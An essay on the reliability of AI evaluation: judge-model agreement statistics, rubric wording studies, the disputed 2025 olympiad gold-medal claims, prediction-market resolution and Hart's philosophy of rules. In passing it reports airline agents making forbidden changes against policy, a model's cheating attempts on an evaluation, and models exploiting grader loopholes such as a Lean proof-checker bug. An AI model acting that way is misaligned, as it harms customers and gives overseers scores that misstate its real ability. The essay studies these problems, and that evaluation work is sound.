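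The simplest measure of agreement between two graders is raw agreement, the share of outputs to which they give the same verdict. It can be misleading when nearly everything passes. Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 outputs, and they agree on 84: they both pass 82 and both fail 2. If each had handed out 90 passes at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 outputs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

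*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Here κ is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each grader had passed 50 outputs and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.50 and κ would be 0.68.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two judge models apply 931 criteria to the work of three AI research tools. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, but κ was only 0.53. They disagreed on about 28% of the criteria that involved critical analysis, and on 14% to 15% of those about depth or listing things. Both judges ranked the three tools in the same order, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant for only one judge.

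### 929 disputed passes

A customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel a booking. The agent cancels it against the airline's policy, and the conversation ends politely. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) found that a judge model passed this conversation but the benchmark's own scoring failed it.

The example comes from tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Two agent models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 90 airline and retail tasks three times each under four sets of safeguards, for a total of 2,160 episodes. The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's required actions with an answer key. The judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, was given the conversation and the agent's tool calls, but not the answer key or the company's policy.

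When the judge scored an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed 17 that the benchmark passed. These counts mean the judge passed about 96% of all episodes and would have agreed with the benchmark on about 53% by chance, so κ is about 0.07.

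A third evaluator was a short program that Im calls the boundary evaluator. It checks whether the agent changed the database and whether the task called for a change. It marked a little under half of the 929 disputed episodes as failures, which supports the benchmark's verdict on those episodes. Its passes are weaker evidence, because an agent that changes the wrong booking still passes if the task called for some change.

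To find out which evaluator was right, two people labelled a sample of 120 episodes without seeing the automatic verdicts. They recorded whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and changed data only when it should have. On whether the request was handled correctly, the benchmark's scoring matched the human labels in an estimated 81.8% of all episodes, the boundary evaluator in 76.6% and the judge in 58.4%. Almost all the judge's errors were false passes. The benchmark also failed work that the people considered correct in about 11% of episodes.

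Im also gave the full transcripts of the 120 episodes to several judge models, with and without the policy. The sample included 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden change and 55 in which the people thought the agent had done everything right.

| Evaluator | Match with people on handling the request | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
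| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |

The written policy made almost no difference to the weaker judge. The stronger judge caught every forbidden change once it had the policy, but it also gave failing grades to most of the episodes in which the agent had done nothing wrong.

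The benchmark's scoring was therefore closest to the human labels, but Im concludes that the evaluators measure different things and that a team should decide what it wants to measure before choosing one. The benchmark and the boundary evaluator also had an advantage because both used information from the answer key, which a company running a live service would not normally have.

The policy was hard for people to apply as well. At first, the two annotators agreed in only 65% of episodes on whether the agent had followed it. They then met and clarified the criterion, agreeing to judge the final state and ignore any mistakes the agent had corrected along the way. Whether this helped depends on the measure. When they labelled the episodes again, raw agreement rose to 74%, but κ slipped from 0.32 to 0.31 because both annotators were now calling more episodes compliant, which raised the agreement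 expected by chance. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, rose from 0.32 to 0.60.

The safeguards in the experiment were also an attempt to apply written rules. A verifier model checked each change against the policy before the agent made it, and in the strictest version could block it. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes, and none of the safeguards reduced forbidden changes significantly. In one episode, the verifier rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the order's status. It received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status came at character 950. The verifier was like an umpire who knows the rule for a lodged ball but can't see whether the ball has lodged.

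The human labels are the weakest part of this study. One annotator was the paper's author, the other was a colleague, and the sample contained only 11 forbidden changes. All the judge models came from OpenAI. But the gap between 98.2% and 56.2% doesn't depend on the labels, and it is large enough to show that a judge's consistency is a poor guide to whether it can replace the benchmark's scoring.

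### Fixed dice and different umpires

In a wargame, an umpire decides whether each player's action succeeds, and there is no answer key. Umpires in the 1820s used tables and dice. By the 1870s many relied on their own judgement instead, because the rules were too slow. Wargamers still use both approaches. Epstein (2026) tested them with judge models as umpires in *Thumb on the scale*, an October preprint.

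The experiment used 378 actions from nine runs of a scripted exercise about a security incident. For each action, the player states the odds of success and lists points for and against. The adjudicator sets a target and may add or subtract a modifier, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the target. Epstein kept the actions and the die rolls fixed and compared four methods:

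- Rigid: a formula sets the target from the player's stated odds, and the modifier is the number of points for minus the number against, up to 3 either way.
- Semi-Rigid: a judge model starts from the formula and may adjust the result within limits, giving its reasons.
- Free: a judge model sets the target itself.
- Panel: four judge models each rule freely, and the median counts.

Suppose a player claims a 60% chance of success and the die shows 10. In one case, the formula set a target of 9 and added a modifier of 2, so the total was 12 and the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, set the target at 12 with no modifier, so the action failed.

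Epstein had two judge models rule on the actions again and compared the two models. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| What changed | Semi-Rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 ruled again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |

The tighter procedure made both judges much more consistent. The effect of changing the judge is harder to interpret, because even two equivalent judges would differ through random variation. Epstein estimates that random variation alone would change 4.4% of outcomes under Semi-Rigid and 14.7% under Free. Replacing the judge raised those figures by only about three percentage points under either method, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that increase. Under Free, most of the apparent difference between judges is inconsistency that a single judge would also show.

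Copying the formula was not the only reason the judges became consistent. Under Semi-Rigid, Opus was more consistent than Gemini, even though Opus kept the formula's target in only 16% of its rulings and Gemini kept it in 93%.

Total scores hid much of the disagreement between the formula and the panel. The formula passed 271 of the 378 actions and the panel passed 279, a difference of eight, but the panel reversed 40 of the formula's rulings, turning 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. The panel was about as likely to depart from the formula when its members' opinions were close together as when they were far apart, so the spread of opinion didn't help identify the reversals. Members could answer "not sure", but none ever did.

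The tighter procedure improved only the consistency of the rulings. Epstein makes clear that the experiment does not show which rulings were right. The Rigid method gives the same ruling every time, but it accepts the player's stated odds without question, so a player who exaggerates gets an easier target. Epstein also proposes that evaluators publish a statement of their grading methods.

### Several readings of one rule

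A judge model must interpret a vague rule before applying it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently models do this, using 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Five open models judged whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the verdict was not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. One of these rules required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the models disagreed on it more than 85% of the time.

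The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and tested 12 methods of interpretation based on legal practice, giving all the models the same method each time. One method was to read the text narrowly, and another was to read it broadly in light of its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when the verdicts are unanimous and rises as they become more evenly split. With five judges, it is 0.72 bits for a 4–1 split and 0.97 for a 3–2 split. Average entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction on how to interpret the rules. Many of the methods reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did on others.

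This is useful evidence about consistency, but He and colleagues had no correct verdicts to compare with. In some conversations the narrow and broad readings led to opposite results, much as the umpires and the league president disagreed about George Brett's bat. Telling all the graders to use the same reading would have made them agree, but it would not have shown which reading was better.

### Adding detail to a rubric

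Changing a rubric's wording while keeping the outputs the same is the clearest test of whether the wording matters. Han and Kim (2026) did this with five judge models in *Agreement Without Alignment*, committing to their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. They split each rubric into small criteria and had the judges score a sample of outputs. An editor model, given the judges' reasons but no human ratings, then rewrote the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. The judges then scored a different set of outputs with both the old and new rubrics.

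For a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 with the original rubric to 0.65 with the new one. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works for more than two graders. Rewriting the same number of other criteria left agreement at 0.57, so it mattered which criteria the editor chose. But the judges' correlation with experts who had rated the same summaries did not detectably change, going from 0.50 to 0.49. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standards the researchers had set.

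Han and Kim offer a plausible explanation. If a criterion has two possible meanings, an editor who sees only the judges' disagreement can choose one but cannot tell which one the human raters meant. The judges then agree on a reading that may be wrong.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar problem with conventions that a rubric leaves out. Human raters of essays by English learners may compare each essay with those of other learners, even if the rubric doesn't mention it. Where a score depended on such background knowledge, all the language-model judges differed from the human ratings in the same direction. The study could not rule out other causes, such as similar training or a reluctance to give top marks. Baseball's definition of ordinary effort avoids this problem by naming the comparison group, fielders at the same position in the same league.

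The wording of a criterion may also affect a verdict in ways its author did not intend. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a program could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. This is partly expected, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Preliminary tests by Han and Kim give a clearer example. One criterion was met only if the response did not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it asked follow-up questions, then marked the criterion as met. The rule was clear enough, but the judge mixed up which answer meant a pass.

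Longer or more elaborate rubrics can make grading less accurate. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric on four sets of outputs that people had already scored. The simplest gave the judge model the original rubric in a single prompt. In other versions, a language model rewrote the rubric in more detail or split it into weighted sub-criteria.

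The results depended on the task. When GPT-4.1 graded school essays, its average error was about 13% to 14% of the scale for all three versions. On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, its error was 9.8% with the original rubric, 23.5% with sub-criteria and 43.6% with the rewritten rubric. Checking a list of required points one at a time seemed to help some weaker models on biology questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly, possibly by chance. All five judge models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

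These results do not show that detail is bad in itself. The benchmarks' authors wrote the original rubrics, so a judge using them had much the same instructions as the people it was supposed to match. A model that elaborates on a rubric may add requirements that those people never applied.

### Half a mark for the right curve

More detail did help in a study of physics exams, where the researchers knew what the examiners wanted. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 grade 520 submissions from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad selection and a university course. The model used the official rubrics, which already covered partial credit, common errors and alternative solutions, but did not see the official marks.

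The model's total scores were close to the official ones, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in the first round of grading. In the final selection stage, its top five students were the five the examiners had chosen for the national team, though in a different order. It was less reliable on individual question parts, matching the official mark exactly about 63% of the time.

Some of the disagreements arose because the examiners had left conditions unstated. One question asked for a graph of a thermodynamic cycle, and the rubric gave half a mark for the correct shape without describing the curvature. The model often gave the half mark to graphs that curved the wrong way, even though the reference solution it was given included the correct graph. A revised rubric specified which lines should be vertical and how the others should curve, and the model stopped making this mistake in the cases the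 researchers had identified.

For a question about a quantum search algorithm, the original rubric gave one mark for a correct diagram with its symbols explained and two for a detailed mathematical description. The grader had to decide how to mark an incomplete answer. The new rubric divided the three marks among five specific items, such as labelling the axes correctly, which earned half a mark. Across 40 students, exact agreement with the official marks rose from 15% to 45%, and agreement to within half a mark rose from 35% to 80%.

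The improvement is probably real, but the figures may overstate it. The researchers picked these questions because the first round had gone badly, so some improvement was likely on a second attempt. They also wrote the new conditions after studying the disagreements and tested them on the same students' answers. A fairer test would apply the new rubric to answers that nobody had looked at while writing it.

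Human graders may benefit in the same way. Pathak and colleagues cite a study in which four instructors graded 20 physics answers. For answers of middling quality, the instructors' agreement was 0.28 when they gave an overall mark and 0.89 when they used a checklist, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The physics researchers later graded every submission again, and exact agreement on question parts rose from 63% to 70%. The share that differed by more than one mark fell from 13% to 7%. Clearer rubrics can explain only a small part of this, because the three revised questions carried about 3.6% of the marks. This time the researchers also told the model to go through each submission page by page and cite where it found the evidence for each mark. The gain probably came mainly from this more careful search of the students' work.

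## Have written rules prevented disputes over published results?

Once a result is public, people with money or a reputation at stake may challenge it. They can argue about how a rule applies, whether somebody followed it, or whether it is a good rule. Baseball has had all three arguments. The dispute about Addison Barger's ball was about how the lodged-ball rule applied. In the 2019 game between Miami and Tampa Bay, the umpires did not follow the printed rule, which had the right award. The fans who complained about Kevin Kiermaier's double mostly objected to the rule itself. Clearer wording can prevent an argument about how a rule applies, but it can't make an official follow the rule or make people approve of it.

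### How the maths olympiad settles a score

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, a jury of the national team leaders approves the marking schemes before the contest. Afterwards, the leaders mark their own students' work, and graders called coordinators mark it independently using the same schemes. The two sides then meet to agree on a score, and the jury decides if they cannot.

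vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, describes this process from a coordinator's side. The coordinators have to write the scheme before they see any students' work. For a 2024 problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, they worked out almost every possible form that a best strategy could take. That let them define the steps that earned partial credit in wording that was clumsy but "mathematically airtight". In several meetings, vEnhance mostly explained to team leaders what two of these definitions meant. The coordinators never had to consider taking a dispute to the jury that year.

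The coordinators were less successful at predicting answers to a 2025 problem about functions. They argued at length over a deduction that, as far as vEnhance knows, no student made, and did not prepare for some mistakes that students made, such as a construction that was right except for one value. The marking scheme was also harsh, and vEnhance several times had to fetch the coordinator in charge of the problem to assure a leader that it really was that strict. Most of the meetings still went smoothly.

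### Two claims to a gold medal

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 points at that year's olympiad. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. The minimum for a gold medal was 35, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant a silver.

Luong and Lockhart (2025) write in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. They quote the IMO's president confirming the score. According to Scientific American, OpenAI had three former medalists grade its proofs and then posted the proofs online.

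Thang Luong of Google argued that only an evaluation based on the organisers' marking guideline could support a claim to a gold medal, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*. The guideline is confidential, so OpenAI's graders presumably did not have it. His objection was reasonable, because OpenAI had no points to spare and at least one problem had a strict marking scheme. It matters less if OpenAI's proofs, which anyone could read, were complete, because a complete proof should earn seven points under any scheme. A reader who commented on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* checked both companies' answers to three of the problems and expected full marks for all of them.

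People argued more about what "official" meant. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of the olympiad's graders, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few coordinators for their opinion is not the same as submitting work through the IMO's channels. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to grade proofs on the spot. In normal coordination, the graders would have used the confidential scheme and consulted colleagues to keep their marks consistent. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the president's statement, unless the coordinators at the party did not know about Google's arrangement. Google also acknowledged that the IMO had confirmed only that the answers were complete and correct, and had not validated the company's system, processes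 or model.

The companies also disagreed about when they could announce their results. Willison quotes both sides in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the IMO Board had asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI said a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. Both may be telling the truth about what they heard. The grader complained in a blog post that the first announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals.

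*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* states that no formal agreement or regulation covered AI participation in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO had detailed written rules for marking proofs, and few people disputed the marks. They argued about matters those rules did not cover for AI companies, such as who could grade an entry and when a company could publish its results. Nothing required a company to publish a bad result, whereas a student's zero on a problem stays on the public record.

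Some of this was foreseeable. In June, Myers and Buzzard (2025) discussed AI entries on a forum for users of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Joseph Myers thought that AI developers should already have asked the IMO to have coordinators mark their models' proofs after marking the students' work. In July, Myers (2025) posted Lean versions of the problems and argued that companies entering Lean proofs should use the same version so that people could compare their results. The Sizzle quotes a broader warning from the mathematician Terence Tao against simple comparisons between models, or between models and students, when the competing teams had chosen their own test methods.

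People could accept a score of 35 and still disagree about whether the exam was a good test. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* points out that the olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 exam had only one hard problem, which was exceptionally hard. A model could therefore score 35 without solving anything above medium difficulty. Epoch AI saw the results as progress in reliability, not as evidence of a new ability.

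### Later olympiads and coding benchmarks

The organisers of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, were discussing AI entries in the same month. Minutes from IOI (2025) record that talks with sponsors had led to AI companies being invited to compete on site, apparently without the committee's involvement. One member called the reaction to the IMO a cautionary tale, citing the lack of transparency and advance notice. Only one company was due to take part on site.

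The 2026 IMO in Shanghai seems to have had clearer conditions. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, which runs the RedNote app, both reported perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, technology companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the test prohibited human intervention and that the organisers graded the answers. These conditions address several of the complaints from 2025, although most of the information about them comes from the companies. People still ran their own tests outside these conditions. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four other models and announced on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42.

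Disputes over AI coding benchmarks have been more about the quality of the scoring rules than about whether people followed them. OpenAI turned against SWE-bench Pro because of its faulty tasks, not because anyone had run the tests incorrectly. METR applied its standard rule to GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts and still did not trust the result. Clearer wording would not have helped much in either case.

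### How a prediction market pays out

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay a dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The traders know the criteria beforehand and have a financial reason to look for loopholes. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) counts 2.37 million markets on the site Polymarket between November 2022 and September 2026, with about $110 billion in trading volume. Each market has a written rule that defines the event and often names the sources used to settle it.

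When the outcome is known or the deadline passes, someone proposes a result through UMA, a blockchain-based service, and puts up a bond. Others then have a limited time to challenge it. If nobody does, the result becomes final. If somebody does, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on the result. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that they vote in secret, take two to four days to reach a decision, and lose some of their tokens if they vote incorrectly. Only about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Like baseball's ball-and-strike challenges, this process saves effort by assuming that a ruling is right until somebody objects.

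Besides yes or no, voters can decide that it is too early to tell, or choose "Unknown / 50-50", which splits the payout evenly. Forecasting sites that award points instead of money, such as Metaculus, can annul a question so that it counts toward nobody's score, much as the umpires annulled the pitch that killed a dove.

It can also happen that none of a market's possible outcomes fits the actual result. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) gives the example of the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess. The organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market allowed for only one. The rule probably looked complete to whoever wrote it, since a championship normally has a single winner.

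### Zelensky's suit

On 22 May 2025 Polymarket opened a market called "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?" According to *When 50+ News Outlets Say Yes, But the Market Says No* (2025), a post that argues for "Yes", the answer would be yes if someone photographed or filmed the Ukrainian president in a suit by 30 June and credible reporting confirmed it. On 24 June Volodymyr Zelensky wore what 404 Media describes as a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt to a NATO summit, instead of his usual military-style clothes. By the post's count, more than 50 major news outlets called it a suit.

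People disagreed about the meaning of "suit" and about the role of the news reports. According to DL News, Calvin Hamilton, a member of UMA's community, argued that the criteria depended on whether the media believed it was a suit, not on what the voters believed. If he was right, the trigger was easy to observe, because anyone could count the headlines. But the criteria could also mean that Zelensky had to be wearing a suit, and that the reports were only evidence of it. The voters would then have to judge the clothes themselves.

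The token holders voted on three disputes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* lists the results:

| Dispute | Winning option | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | No suit yet | 92.74% |
| 30 June | No suit yet | 93.76% |
| 4 July | No suit | 93.25% |

The market closed as "No" on 8 July, after people had traded $242 million on it. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market* describes an initial UMA ruling of "Yes" that was reversed after challenges. Since all three votes went against "Yes", that ruling was probably a proposal that had not yet gone to a vote. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit, so the two decisions were consistent.

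A share above 90% is weaker evidence than it seems. There is no answer key, so an incorrect vote is in practice one that goes against the majority. Voters therefore have a reason to vote as they expect others to, even if they disagree. Voting power also depends on how many tokens a person holds, and *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* notes that large holders can influence results. The Defiant reports accusations of manipulation after the provisional "Yes" and again after the final "No". By then, people were arguing about both the clothes and who should have the power to decide.

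A market on a baseball game went wrong at about the same time, for a different reason. The Houston Astros beat the Dodgers 18–1, but a $217,000 market paid out as if the Dodgers had won, even though the rule was very clear. CryptoRank's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed 200m Zelensky suit market* attributes the error to a technical glitch and the fact that nobody challenged the result in time. The 1.5% dispute rate is therefore not an error rate, because a wrong result that nobody challenges counts as undisputed.

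### Do disputes just move to the wording?

The view that written rules move disputes from the single case to the wording, rather than ending them, fits only some of these cases. It fits the suit market well, and also the olympiad meetings in which coordinators spent their time explaining definitions, although those meetings ended in agreed scores, a better outcome than the view would suggest. It does not fit the market on the Astros game, because nobody disagreed about what the rule meant. Nor does it fit most of the arguments about AI at the 2025 IMO, which arose because there were no written rules for AI entries.

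Famous disputes are also a biased sample, because one argument about a suit may get hundreds of news stories while a market that pays out without trouble gets none. If about 98.5% of proposals go unchallenged, disputes have not simply moved to the wording in those cases. But the rules may not be the reason, since many markets ask about things like the winner of a game, which people would seldom argue about even without written criteria.

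The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad allows a rough comparison. Students and AI models worked on the same six problems, but only the students had settled rules for taking part, grading and appeals. The students' team leaders argued with coordinators in private and received a score, while the companies and their critics argued in public. The difference can't all be due to the rules, because the companies were competing for publicity, and a journalist is much more likely to write about a disagreement between Google and OpenAI than about one student's missing point.

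A proper test would need similar cases scored with and without rules fixed in advance. Researchers could randomly divide a set of questions or model outputs into two groups. They would publish detailed criteria beforehand for one group, but only the general aim for the other, leaving a judge to decide each case afterwards. The judges, the stakes and the right to appeal would have to be the same for both. The researchers would then count the disputes and record whether each was about what a rule meant, whether it had been followed or whether it was a good rule. An independent panel would also need to check the results, since people may accept a wrong ruling without complaint.

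Such a study would have to be fairly large if disputes were as rare as they are on UMA. If 1.5% of cases led to a dispute with fixed rules and 3% without them, researchers would need about 1,500 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They could use fewer if they chose only borderline cases, where disputes should be more common.

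## Where does the comparison with a ballpark fail?

Even if fixed rules reduced disputes, they might still give an AI evaluation the wrong scores. Baseball's rule-makers can rely on a known set of surfaces, balls that do not adapt to the rules, and parks that change slowly, but evaluators have no such assurances. A more basic difference is that baseball's rules create the result, whereas an evaluation is supposed to measure something that exists independently of the evaluation.

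### Surfaces and meanings

MLB's universal ground rules have only fifteen main provisions for all 30 parks, but they are detailed enough to cover the guy-wires that hold up the backstop. Umpires can check the list against the park before a game.

A ball can take infinitely many paths through a park, so variety alone does not explain why text is harder. Baseball's rules let an umpire ignore most of that variety. Once he knows what the ball hit, whether it had bounced and who had touched it, he can make the award without knowing its speed or spin.

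No short list of features determines whether a text is right. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings, while "Nobody passed" and "Everyone failed" share no words but mean the same thing. A program that compared spelling would get both pairs wrong. Actions are no easier to score, because an agent that chooses among ten actions twenty times can produce 10²⁰ different sequences, and the order may matter. For example, an agent that pays a refund before checking the refund policy has made a mistake, even if the policy happens to allow the refund.

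Small changes can matter just as much in Lean, the language for computer-checkable proofs, even though it has no ambiguous words. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The statement leaves out the word "positive", and Lean's natural numbers include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

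Different Lean statements can also express the same mathematics. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe two versions of a problem about "perfect sets". The first spells out the definition, because Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, had no term for it at the time. The second uses the term that Mathlib later added. A mathematician would treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean someone has to prove that they are equivalent. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which tests how well models translate 227 textbook statements into Lean, has no official translations to compare the models' translations with, since a statement may have several good ones.

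In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H.L.A. Hart imagines a world with a finite number of features, where people know every way those features can combine. Legislators there could provide for every case in advance, and nobody applying their rules would have to make a choice. Real legislators can't do this, because they don't know everything that may happen and haven't worked out what they want in cases they haven't imagined. When they ban vehicles from a park, they are thinking of cars and buses, and have not decided what to do about a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this the open texture of rules, meaning that a general term has clear cases but also doubtful ones at the edge.

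A ballpark is fairly close to Hart's imaginary world, though a bird can still fly into a pitch and people can still argue about what "lodged" means. An evaluation with open-ended questions is much further from it. Suppose a rubric for medical conversations requires the model to recommend seeing a doctor, and the user is a doctor asking about a patient. Whoever wrote the rubric probably never considered this case, and a strict grader would fail a sensible answer that left this out. Hart warns against this kind of result when he criticizes settling cases in advance but "in the dark".

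This objection is weaker when the evaluator can score an outcome instead of text. A reservations database has a fixed set of fields, and a program can inspect all of them, much as an umpire can inspect a wall. The evaluator still has to decide which final states of the database are acceptable, but does not need a rule for every sentence the agent might write.

### Fielders respond to rules too

A ball bounces the same way whether the ground rules make it worth two bases or four, but a model may behave differently under a different scoring rule. Developers often train models with rewards from an automatic grader, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, whether the model earned the reward by solving the problem or by exploiting a fault in the grader. Developers can also write prompts to suit a particular rule. If blank and wrong answers both score zero, for example, they can tell the model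 always to guess.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a bug in older versions of Lean that let a proof-search command report success without producing a properly checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had this fault. They conclude that models trained with rewards from such checks will find and exploit any loophole that increases the reward.

Three proofs are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to. He develops software for checking Lean proofs, so he would probably hear of a case. Both accounts can be true if training can reinforce a faulty command that the model found by chance. An evaluator would then get false passes even though the model had not been looking for a bug.

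Baseball players respond to rules as well. Justin Dean raised his arms over Addison Barger's hit because a dead ball was better for his team. The infield fly rule exists because a fielder could otherwise drop an easy catch on purpose and get two outs instead of one. Some universal ground rules also govern players' conduct. A fielder may reach into a dugout to make a catch but may not step into it, and nobody may bring a chair from the dugout onto the field.

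Fielders can exploit rules as models can, but the comparison still fails in two ways. First, a fielder may deal with a stuck ball only a few times in his career, while a model in training can face the same grader many thousands of times, so exploiting a loophole can become a habit. Second, a fielder who exploits a rule is still playing baseball, and his team's win counts, but when a model exploits a grader, its score no longer measures what the evaluator wanted to measure.

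### New models and old rules

A club can't rebuild its outfield during a series, but an evaluator's software may change in that time. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that a Lean benchmark can stop working within months because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. People then repair it in different ways. The researchers examined seven versions of one benchmark, miniF2F, and noted that papers often don't specify which version they used.

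A new generation of models can also expose faults in a rule that has not changed. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check every proof. According to Breitner, people found very few serious bugs in it for many years. Then in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and discoveries briefly spiked in the kernel and other proof checkers. The ballpark equivalent would be a new generation of hitters who could reach parts of the roof that had never needed a rule.

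The comparison mostly holds when rules need revising, since MLB reissues its ground rules every season and an evaluator can revise a scoring rule as often as necessary. The practical problem is that scores from different versions of the rule are not comparable. If a revised rule adds three percentage points to every model's score, a new model may seem better than last year's when only the grader has changed. The evaluator can fix this by rescoring the old outputs, if they were kept.

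### A double is whatever the rules award

The National League turned the bounced home run into a double for the 1931 season. Such a hit had really been a home run under the old rule and became a double under the new one, so the change did not correct a measurement. The philosopher John Searle called rules of this kind constitutive, because they create the thing they govern. A speed limit, by contrast, regulates driving, which would happen without it. Games are the standard example of constitutive rules, and Kwak (2017) notes in *What's in a Game?* that Searle and Hart both return to them repeatedly. The Volokh Conspiracy uses balls and strikes as an example. Calling a pitch a ball gives it a status under the rules and does not penalize the pitcher, who has not broken a rule.

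An evaluation is supposed to measure something that exists apart from its scoring rule. If a patch solves the pylint task but the tests reject it over a function name, the verdict is wrong, even if the rule is precise and public and the program applies it perfectly. In baseball, the rule itself defines the automatic double, so people could call the award unfair after Kevin Kiermaier's hit, but they couldn't say the hit was really something else.

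Hart's discussion of scorers helps to separate two kinds of mistake. He first describes a game in which the players keep score themselves and usually agree. They then appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. This settles disputes quickly, but the scorer may be careless or drunk, and may record a run when the batsman never moved. (Hart's scorer decides the score of the game, so he is more like a baseball umpire than the official scorer who rules on hits and errors.)

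Once a game has an official scorer, the score is in one sense whatever he says it is, because nobody can overrule him. But appointing him doesn't change the scoring rule, which he has a duty to apply. A player who says the scorer got it wrong may be correct, even though the ruling stands. In the game Hart calls "scorer's discretion", the only rule is the scorer's choice, and only there would it make no sense to call a ruling wrong. Hart thinks a game can survive some bad rulings, but if they become frequent, or the scorer rejects the rule altogether, people are no longer playing baseball or cricket.

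A grader can make the mistake that Hart describes, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when its verdict contradicted a clear criterion. But an evaluation can also go wrong when the grader follows the rule exactly. The plain meaning of the scoring rule is the only standard of correctness for Hart's scorer, while an evaluator must also consider whether the rule measures the ability in question. Replacing an erratic judge model with a program prevents many misapplications of the rule but may leave every flaw in the rule itself.

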